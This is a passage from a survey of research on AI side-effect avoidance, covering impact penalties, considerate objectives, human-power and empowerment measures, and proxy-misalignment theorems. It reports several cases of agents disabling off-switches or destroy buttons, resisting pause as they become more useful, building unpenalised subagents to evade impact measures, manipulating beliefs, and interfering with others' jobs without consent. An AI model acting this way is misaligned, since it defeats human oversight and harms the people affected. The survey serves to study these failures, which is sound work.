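The stepwise baseline can miss effects that take time to appear. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the switch determines whether the agent stays on or shuts down. A simpler AUP agent that learned without a model of the world disabled the switch for this reason. The full method simulates what follows if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. These simulations, called *inaction rollouts*, show the difference between a working and a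 disabled switch.

Krakovna and colleagues used a version of the stepwise baseline with rollouts in their published method, and it prevented both interference and offsetting in their tests. They also point out that doing nothing can cause harm. If a car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats is no loss, so the agent would not be penalised for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to specify it for driving and specify a different baseline for every other task.

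### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they add an auxiliary reward:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability of task i. In the experiments, every possible goal state was equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal of task i from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise.

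This basic form of the method gives the agent an incentive to interfere. A customer who eats the sushi makes every future task involving that sushi impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues define an *interference incentive* as existing when, with the reward for the current task set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. To remove it, they imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent receives credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the task's goal, so it earns nothing for a task that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this works in any deterministic environment.

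In such a world, each Vᵢ becomes the smaller of the two agents' values. The sum over future tasks is 0.9025 with the crate still in the doorway, 0.855 if the robot moves the crate to the bay, and 0.225 if the robot moves it to the corner. The drops of 0.0475 and 0.6775 equal the relative reachability penalties, so the future-task method provides a justification for that earlier measure as well as a new formula.

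The experiments again used gridworlds. An agent that calculated the auxiliary reward exactly interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. In the three side-effect gridworlds where exact calculation was feasible, the agent caused no side effects. On a larger puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that estimated the reward with a neural network averaged 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

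The reference agent starts from the beginning of the episode, so this is the older inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which an agent must open a door to leave a house for the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. The broken vase then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the inaction baseline, the agent does gain by closing the door, because the comparison is with a world in which it never left the house.

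But closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt both undo an effect the agent caused. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task and opening the door was not. Neither baseline captures that distinction, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to later work.

The idea is less speculative when designers know roughly which tasks will follow. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot that moves blocks includes the expected effort of later tasks in its plans. In one example, a planner that considered only the current task put a block in a region that the next task needed, and had to move it again. The anticipatory planner used slightly more effort at the start to put the block out of the way.

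### From the agent's options to other agents' interests

All three measures are based on what the agent itself can still do, which may differ from what matters to other people. An assistant that forwards a confidential email to the wrong person can still carry out nearly every office task it could before, so a measure based on those tasks would record almost no loss.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore have the agent take account of what happens to others. They begin from a remark by Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is itself a proxy, since nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Their agent finishes its task, and then others act in the world it has left behind. It does not need to know who they are, only a set of possible value functions V, each giving somebody's expected return from a state, with a probability P(V) for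 each. The agent's reward becomes:

α₁r₁ on every step before the last

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′) on the step that ends its task in state s′

Here r₁ is the agent's original reward and F combines the interests of the other agents. The weights α₁ and α₂, called *caring coefficients*, set how much the agent counts its own task and the interests of others, and it ignores whichever has a weight of 0. Alamdari and colleagues give three versions of F and illustrate them with several agents who enter a room at different points to play with a doll. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the agent that acts first decides where to leave the doll.

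| What F counts | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) V(s′) | Nearer to most of the others |
| Worst case | min V(s′) | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was, because moving it would hurt one agent |

The worst case is the minimum over all value functions with non-zero probability, and s₀ is the starting state. The expected-value version lets large gains for some outweigh losses for others. The loss-only version is closest to the earlier impact measures, but it should also lead to interference because it compares with the starting state. If other people's prospects would decline for reasons unrelated to the agent, the agent gets more reward by preventing the decline, even if they chose it.

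In a variant for agents that act at the same time, the considerate agent gets a share of the others' rewards as they receive them. In one example, two agents each have to build a box in a workshop that has a single key. With α₁ = 1 and a very low α₂, the considerate agent left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the considerate agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so an α₂ just above 1/90, or about 0.011, was enough to prevent this serious harm. Above α₂ = 1, the considerate agent let the other use the key first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8, leaving the total unchanged.

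Large weights can also produce strange behaviour. In another gridworld, the shortest route to an exit crosses someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the considerate agent walked round the garden, but with a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the longer route. At that weight, each walk through the garden counts as a loss of 200 points, more than the 50 the agent lost by building the fence.

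These results depend on the agent having suitable value functions. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to show how an agent could acquire realistic ones, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may have very different scales. If one person's losses reach the thousands and another's never exceed ten, the first person's losses will dominate the sum unless somebody adjusts the weights.

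The follow-up paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), presents the same reward as a way for an agent to respect people with different values. In its main example, a robot chef in a shared student kitchen should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food. The paper reports no new experiments. It suggests giving more weight to the worst-off people, and describes a version in which F is the probability that the next person can start whatever task they attempt. That version protects what people can do without estimating how much they value it, an idea that the human power objective takes much further.

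### The cost of preventing change

An impact penalty can prevent good changes as well as bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising every difference, as AUP does, may impede desirable change more than penalising losses alone. AUP can also stop an agent from finishing its task. When an episode ends, the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals its scaling term and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found in their tests that an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

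Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a case in which the right action is destructive. They based six gridworlds on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent receives an AUP-style penalty for losses only. When a vat with nobody inside stood between the agent and its goal, 99.5% of vats survived with the penalty, compared with 3.8% under the task reward alone. When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent with the penalty rescued them in only 0.3% of cases.

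Tong and colleagues' remedy resembles the considerate objective. They added a term that values the other person's position by the utilities the agent itself could attain there, so freeing the person counts as a gain. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still left 99.2% of empty vats intact. The design of the gridworlds helped, because an agent that enters a vat is stuck there until the episode ends and so learns that being in a vat is bad. The method would be less reliable if the other person needed something that had never mattered to the agent.

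Another response is to adjust the penalty according to results. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models by replacing the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action and Δ adds up how far each overseer's score differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. After each step, λ changes much like the multiplier in the Lagrangian method:

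λ ← λ + η(loss − target)

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below the target, whatever situations arise, if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers give every other action a different score from it.

They tested the method on text adventure games in which the player faces moral choices. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, an agent with no penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49.0. Always taking the baseline action reduced violations to zero and the reward to 35.0. The method also kept violation rates close to their targets in a second test, in which weaker models reviewed a stronger model's code.

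This makes the weight much easier to choose, but it gives up much of the original aim, because somebody still had to define the harms. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, which a language model counted under 13 categories. The loss was based on the same count. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run rate suits frequent, observable violations better than very rare catastrophes.

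Designers also need to reward the agent for getting something done, whichever penalty they choose. In *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties that a program can check, training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper calls this the *inaction trap*.

### Handing the work to another system

A penalty on one agent's actions may not cover another system that the agent builds. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of posts from 2020, Armstrong imagines an agent that builds a *subagent*, a second machine that pursues the original goal without any penalty. The original agent does nothing from then on, so its penalty is zero under the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that this strategy defeats every impact measure that uses the plain stepwise baseline.

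Inaction rollouts partly address the subagent problem. A simulation of what follows the building of a subagent includes everything the subagent does, so the agent is penalised for those effects when it builds the machine. But AUP measures only the original agent's abilities. A penalty that deters a robot from acquiring a master key may not stop it from building a second robot that acquires one, as long as the first robot's own abilities stay level. In an *Appendix* to the series, Armstrong adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to hold the original agent's attainable utilities at whatever level keeps the penalty low. It is unclear how often an agent could build such a machine without incurring a large penalty along the way, and the argument rests on small worked examples, not on experiments with trained systems.

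Armstrong also finds that a subagent makes no difference if the measure does not refer to a particular agent's abilities and the baseline is inaction from the start. That favours measures of what happens to other people. The considerate objective counts a loss to somebody whether the agent or its subagent causes it, but only if the value functions correctly predict what the subagent will do.

### Avoiding the end of the episode

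Alamdari and colleagues report a weakness in the considerate objective. The agent takes account of other agents only when its task ends, so if their expected return is negative, it may do better by never finishing.

Suppose the other agents can expect a return of −15 whatever the agent does, because their tasks take time. Let α₁ = 1, α₂ = 10 and γ = 0.99, and let the agent receive a reward of −1 for each step. Finishing immediately scores −1 + 0.99 × (−150) = −149.5, whereas never finishing scores −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The agent therefore keeps going to avoid being penalised for negative returns it did not cause. Counting only losses does not help, because F would be −15 even if the agent had changed nothing.

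Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Never finishing then gives a total reward of minus infinity, which is worse than any finite penalty. The example does not meet the first condition because it uses discounting, which limits the total loss from delay to 100.

The future-task method avoids the problem through the factor D(s), which reduces the auxiliary reward to a fraction 1 − γ on each step before the task ends. An agent that stays in one state forever therefore earns (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 times the auxiliary reward, the same as it would get by stopping there.

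## Making long-term human power the objective

An impact penalty limits the damage an agent does while it pursues some other task. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes dropping the other task and making people's ability to pursue their own goals the whole objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the theory and derives most of its formulas from axioms, explicit conditions a measure must satisfy.

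*Human power* here means how many possible goals a person can attain, and how reliably. The robot, which stands for any AI system, uses a world model to predict the results of each action, and a second model of how each person would act if they had a particular goal. It does not try to infer what anyone currently wants, because human goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty from behaviour. If a worker is shut out of a storeroom, the robot has a reason to unlock it whether or not the worker wants anything inside.

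### What one person can attain

A goal is a set of states, namely those in which the thing somebody might want is true. "The crate is in the bay" is one example. The list of possible goals must cover every state, so that at least one goal on it holds whatever happens. For each goal g, the robot calculates the person's *capability* in state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s

C(s, g) = 0 if the run ends in s without g

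C(s, g) = γ_h × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor for delay. Capability is the discounted probability that the person attains the goal. If someone is certain to reach the goal in ten steps and γ_h = 0.99, their capability is about 0.90. The expectation uses the person's predicted behaviour, so mistakes, habits and false beliefs reduce capability.

This formula is based on six axioms. Among other things, they require capability to be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, 1 once the goal holds, and less than 1 before then. Capability in one state must also depend only on the distribution of its values in the next. Heitzig and Potham prove that capability must then have the form F(E[f(C)]), where f and F are increasing functions. The axioms do not narrow the form further, and they describe using plain averaging and multiplication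 by γ_h as a pragmatic choice of the simplest form.

The person's power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Each part of this formula comes from a different requirement. The names of the goals must not matter, a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect how those states compare, and unattainable goals must add nothing. Together, these requirements make power an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so each term has to curve upwards. Shrinking every capability by the same factor must not change the ranking of states, so the terms have to be C^ζ with ζ above 1. Finally, a person's total power across two unrelated situations must equal the sum of their power in each, which requires the logarithm.

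Suppose a warehouse worker has already met one goal and has two more within reach, with ζ = 2 and no discounting. If the worker is certain to attain whichever of the two they choose, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the worker has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of power. If each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, the sum is 1 + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5 and the worker has 0.58 bits. One bit corresponds to a free choice between two certain goals. Four goals with a 50% chance of success count as much as one certain goal when ζ = 2, but as much as two when ζ = 1.

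Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 largely on grounds of symmetry. Somebody who can bring about any of k outcomes for sure has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks the outcome instead, with each equally likely, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is the negative of the first figure when ζ = 2. This argument is weak because it leaves the starting state out of the list of goals. In the full theory, some goal always holds already, so nobody's power falls below zero.

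### Combining people, moments and possible futures

The present power of a whole population is:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h(s))

The sum has one term for each person h. People with little power contribute large terms, and somebody with unlimited power contributes nothing. Heitzig and Potham take this last property as an axiom and call it disempowerment focus. Other axioms require the measure to treat everyone alike and to rise when any individual's power rises. Adding either of two further conditions is then enough to fix the exponential form. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises the measure. The other is that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly the measure favours people with less power.

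Two further formulas combine the values of P over time and over possible futures:

T = −log₂ Σ γ_rᵏ × 2^(−ηP(s_k))

L(s) = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)]

Here s_k is the state k steps from now and γ_r is the robot's own discount factor. At these two stages the axioms allow three kinds of formula: one is unaffected by how unevenly power is spread, one rewards an uneven spread and one penalises it. Choosing among them is a value judgement. Heitzig and Potham choose the third kind, with η and ρ above zero, because they want the robot to avoid uneven power over time and to reduce uncertainty.

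The table compares an even spread with an uneven one that has the same average. It sets ξ, η and ρ to 1 and ignores discounting.

| What the two figures describe | 2 bits and 2 bits | 0 bits and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | P = 1 | P = −0.09 |
| Two moments | T = 1 | T = −0.09 |
| Two equally likely futures | L = 2 | L = 0.91 |

Aversion to inequality also gives a person's last choice limited protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking somebody from 1 bit to 0 cannot improve P, however much k other people gain, if those others start with 1 bit each and k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, the value they chose in 2025, this guarantee covers only one beneficiary. If three people have 1 bit each, the robot can improve P by taking away one person's only choice and raising the other two to just above 2 bits. If the others start with 10 bits each, more than 512 of them have to gain before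 P improves. A larger ξ protects against larger groups, but no fixed value protects one person against a group of any size.

The robot then chooses its actions at random, with better actions more likely:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(β_r Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))]

If one action is one bit better than another, a robot with β_r = 5 is 32 times as likely to choose it. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised the measure might push those aspects to terrible values.

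### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behaviour in several small models. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person. More options make more goals attainable but also lead to more mistakes. The best number is about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β_h measures how rational the person is. With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer 19 options.

Heitzig and Potham present this as a robot that avoids overwhelming people, but the person in their model would pick the intended option from that menu only 53% of the time. For fairly rational people, the success rate at the best menu size is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, or about half when ζ = 2. Raising it to 90% would require a ζ of about 10. The choice of ζ therefore matters much more in practice than the symmetry argument suggests.

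The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, and 10% of the person's responses are mistakes. The robot can act on the first order or wait until the person confirms it one or more times. If a confirmation fails, the process starts again. With γ_h = 0.99, the person's capability for each action is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking once is best because a second question prevents few further mistakes and adds delay. The 2025 paper had the robot ask twice in such a case. With γ_h = 0.999, delay matters less and asking twice becomes best.

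The robot also gains by making binding commitments, such as labelling a button and always doing what the label says. A rational person who knows how the robot will react can plan better and so attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot never does worse by committing to what it would have done anyway than by leaving the person to guess.

Their model of shutdown is less reassuring. A person has y bits of power while the robot is active and only x bits when it is not. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button has some value because it gives the person another choice. But pressing pause removes the robot's help temporarily, and pressing destroy removes it permanently. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

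How readily it allows pausing depends on how useful it is and how often it expects the person to press the button. In a simulation with y = 100 and x = 90, the robot enabled the pause button only if the probability of a press was below about 1 in 11 at each opportunity. That calculation values each state by a power of the number of bits, whereas the objective as defined raises 2 to that number, which makes losses count for far more. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, solving the same model with the defined objective gives this condition for enabling the pause button:

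γ_r × p × (2^d − 1) < 1

Here p is the probability of a press and d = y − x is the number of bits the robot's help adds. With d = 10 and γ_r = 0.99, p must be below about 1 in 1,000. In both versions, the more a robot helps, the less willing it is to be paused. This is troubling because people would find it hardest to stop the systems they most depended on.

Heitzig and Potham expect several other behaviours without proving them. The robot would usually divide resources equally, follow social norms that help people coordinate, and hold back the means of self-harm unless it thought the person very unlikely to use them. It would also protect its own existence and might acquire more power for itself than for anyone else, for instance through research findings that only it could understand.

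The experimental evidence comes from a single gridworld in the 2025 paper. A person stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open, and any open square could be the person's goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about which square the person wanted to reach. The experiment shows that the objective can produce a helpful sequence of actions, but it doesn't test any of the rules for sharing power because it involved only one person and no conflict of interest.

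### What the measure can miss

Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot might manipulate people's beliefs. Capability depends on what people will actually attain, and false beliefs sometimes help them attain more. If everyone would cooperate only because they wrongly expected others to cooperate, the robot would score better by encouraging the error. Designers might discourage this by subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and how the robot expects them to behave, but they would then have another measure to get right.

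Heitzig and Potham are also concerned about "wishful thinking" in the world model. The robot calculates people's power, which it never observes directly, from predictions about what they would do if they had goals that they mostly do not have. These predictions are difficult to check, and a training process that favoured high scores could produce a model that overstates what people can do. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people, which nobody has yet carried out.

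The list of possible goals can also distort the result, since it may divide some matters more finely than others. Suppose a world model records which of 16 radio stations is playing in a break room and whether a worker is inside or outside the building. If each combination is a goal and the worker can attain all 32, the worker has 5 bits of power. Locking the exit removes 1 bit, while taking away the radio removes 4. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list by making every state in the world model a goal, but in this example that gives the same result. By choosing how much detail the model records, the designer therefore determines which freedoms count most, perhaps without noticing.

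Another risk is that people come to depend on the robot and have high power only while it works. The suggested remedy is to have the robot plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

### Empowerment, an older measure without goals

Earlier work on making AI increase people's influence mostly used *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is an information measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states:

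empowerment = max MI(actions; later state)

MI stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent could produce. The probabilities that give the maximum are used only to assess the agent's situation, and *Empowerment* (2013) notes that an agent driven by empowerment does not actually choose its actions with those probabilities.

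Human power and empowerment are closely related in a simple one-step choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that human power is at least as large as empowerment if every outcome is a goal, the person is perfectly rational and ζ = 1. The two measures differ when people make mistakes. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, and would have no reason to ask for confirmation or make commitments.

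The measures also differ when some influence is useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person attain one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which makes 13 histories and only 3.7 bits. Maximising empowerment therefore selects the board. Maximising human power selects the second interface, because every capability is 1 with that interface and 0 with the board.

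Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and human power averaged 0.58 on a scale where 1 means two measures rank the states identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was a possible goal and no influence was useless. The researchers do not claim that either measure alone is a safe objective, and they mention separate work on how an agent could exploit the human power measure by influencing which goals are on the list.

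One practical advantage of empowerment is that developers have already used an approximation of it to train a language model. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. A second language model identified these points by estimating how predictable the next stretch of code was. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted a larger share of them.

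The result supports the idea that assistants should leave decisions to people. It is weaker evidence for maximising a measure of power, because the training rule was a threshold on predictability and the assistant never planned how to increase anyone's influence over time. The assistant also helped one programmer at a time, and the setting included nobody else who could lose out.

### Helping one person at another's expense

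Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens when somebody else is present. They used effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policies people actually follow instead of the maximum. If Eᵢ(s) is person i's effective empowerment over the next few steps from state s, then the total under an assistant's policy π is:

Jᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Eᵢ(sₜ)]

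The assistant maximises this discounted sum for its user. Yang and colleagues define *bystander disempowerment* as the difference between the bystander's total under a reference policy and under the assistant's learned policy:

D = J_bystander(reference) − J_bystander(learned)

A positive D means that the bystander has lost influence. Yang and colleagues prove that D is positive when the assistant makes trade-offs that reduce the bystander's influence often enough for the losses to exceed any gains it brings the bystander elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the assistant can reduce the bystander's influence without hostile intent, just by ignoring the losses.

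Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability. Each layout was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people walked towards goals that moved once they reached them. The reference assistant acted at random, and the researchers calculated empowerment over three steps. At each level of capability, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a particular goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

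| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%, and the objective made a significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. Greater capability did not always make things worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that could move any box accidentally harmed the bystander less often because it had more ways to help its user.

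The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects under the two objectives. The assistant that pursued the user's goal seems to have treated the bystander as an obstacle and froze them repeatedly. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze them, probably because its calculation treated their movements as random and so already allowed for them. If so, the lower rate came from a false assumption, since the bystander followed a planned route. The rate would then not be evidence that the objective itself protects bystanders, and a more accurate prediction might remove the protection.

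The percentages also depend on which reference policy serves as the baseline, a choice that caused much trouble for impact penalties too. In some layouts the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the same behaviour would not have counted as disempowerment. The rates apply to small grids full of obstacles and are not estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders.

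### Who is counted

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment in 110 further layouts. Maximising the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and point out that there is no agreed way to choose better weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each could do.

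Heitzig and Potham's objective includes everyone from the start and gives more weight to changes for people with few options, instead of simply adding up everyone's power. Trapping a bystander who has few options sharply increases that person's term in P, while P changes very little when a user who already has many options gains more. This addresses the most basic fault in an assistant that counts only its user. However, the objective still allows harm to the bystander if enough other people gain enough to outweigh it, and it doesn't protect a bystander who is missing from the world model.

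Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the robot serves a particular user but may take only actions that keep expected long-term human power at least as high as if today's level continued forever. The user could ask for ordinary help, within a limit set by everyone else's power. As with the budgets in constrained reinforcement learning, designers would have to make sure that some useful policy could meet this limit.

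Counting everyone becomes harder when the robot's actions affect who exists. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large-scale use would raise problems of population ethics and of who counts as human, and these could be serious under their formula. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. Adding a third person with 3 bits reduces P to about 1.4, although nobody has lost any power. If someone dies and the robot keeps counting them at zero bits, P falls sharply, as it should, but P may rise if the robot removes them from the list.

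The same difficulty arises with time. Every further step adds a positive term to the sum inside T, so a history that ends scores better than one that continues with the same power. Ending it scores as high as giving everyone unlimited power from then on. A designer could prevent this by fixing the list of people and the number of steps, and counting power as zero after a death or an early end. The axioms do not supply these rules, which would be as important to keeping the robot safe as the axioms themselves.

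People may also have separate assistants that differ in which people they take into account. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. The agents ran on current language models and shared a computing budget, a clinic calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. None of them maximised a measure of power. The single agent produced better group results in all four settings. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a single agent and 30% as a team whose members could exchange messages.

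In the same setting, agents from the GPT and Qwen families stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. The group's score was usually higher in runs with such interference than in runs of the same scenario without it, so a higher score did not mean the agents had respected each person's choices.

Counting everyone in one objective improved group results, but so did more specific instructions. Much of the gap came from poor coordination, including agents in large teams that never acted. In the clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever lost their slot. More specific instructions raised the Claude Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

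## The case that no fixed measure of outcomes is safe under strong optimisation

Designers can usually repair a fault in a safety measure once they notice it, for example by penalising strained shoulders, choosing a better baseline, or including the bystander in the objective. Sceptics argue that such repairs are not enough for a very capable system, because it searches through far more possibilities than its designers can consider and can sacrifice anything the measure still omits. Several groups of researchers have proved theorems that formalise this concern, and how far these apply to real systems depends on their assumptions.

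### Attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The designer gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

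Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the squares of their values can total at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus quality, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table adds illustrative starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

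| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains the last row. If the optimisation settles at a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts.

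Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the result is disastrous. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute gives diminishing returns in utility for the resources it uses. Under these conditions, fully optimising a proxy that omits any attribute brings utility down to any given level or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The recommender loses less than two points because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, but a robot whose proxy omits workers' safety could do much more damage.

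An objective that includes every attribute people value can still go wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with each of these attributes but weigh them differently from how people do. An optimiser will end up at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, for any such point, one of these proxies will lead a strong enough optimiser to an outcome that people value no more than that point. For example, a restaurant's AI system might have an objective that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

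Cross and colleagues also prove that a proxy can agree almost perfectly with people's values and still be unsafe to optimise. Their example matches those values almost exactly in almost every state, but its score has a narrow spike at the worst state. Random tests would almost never find the spike, but a strong enough optimiser would. They acknowledge that this proxy is not natural, and that their theorem shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

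### When improving the proxy can never make things worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can be certain that a higher proxy score will never mean a worse result. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the two functions are *unhackable*. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it.

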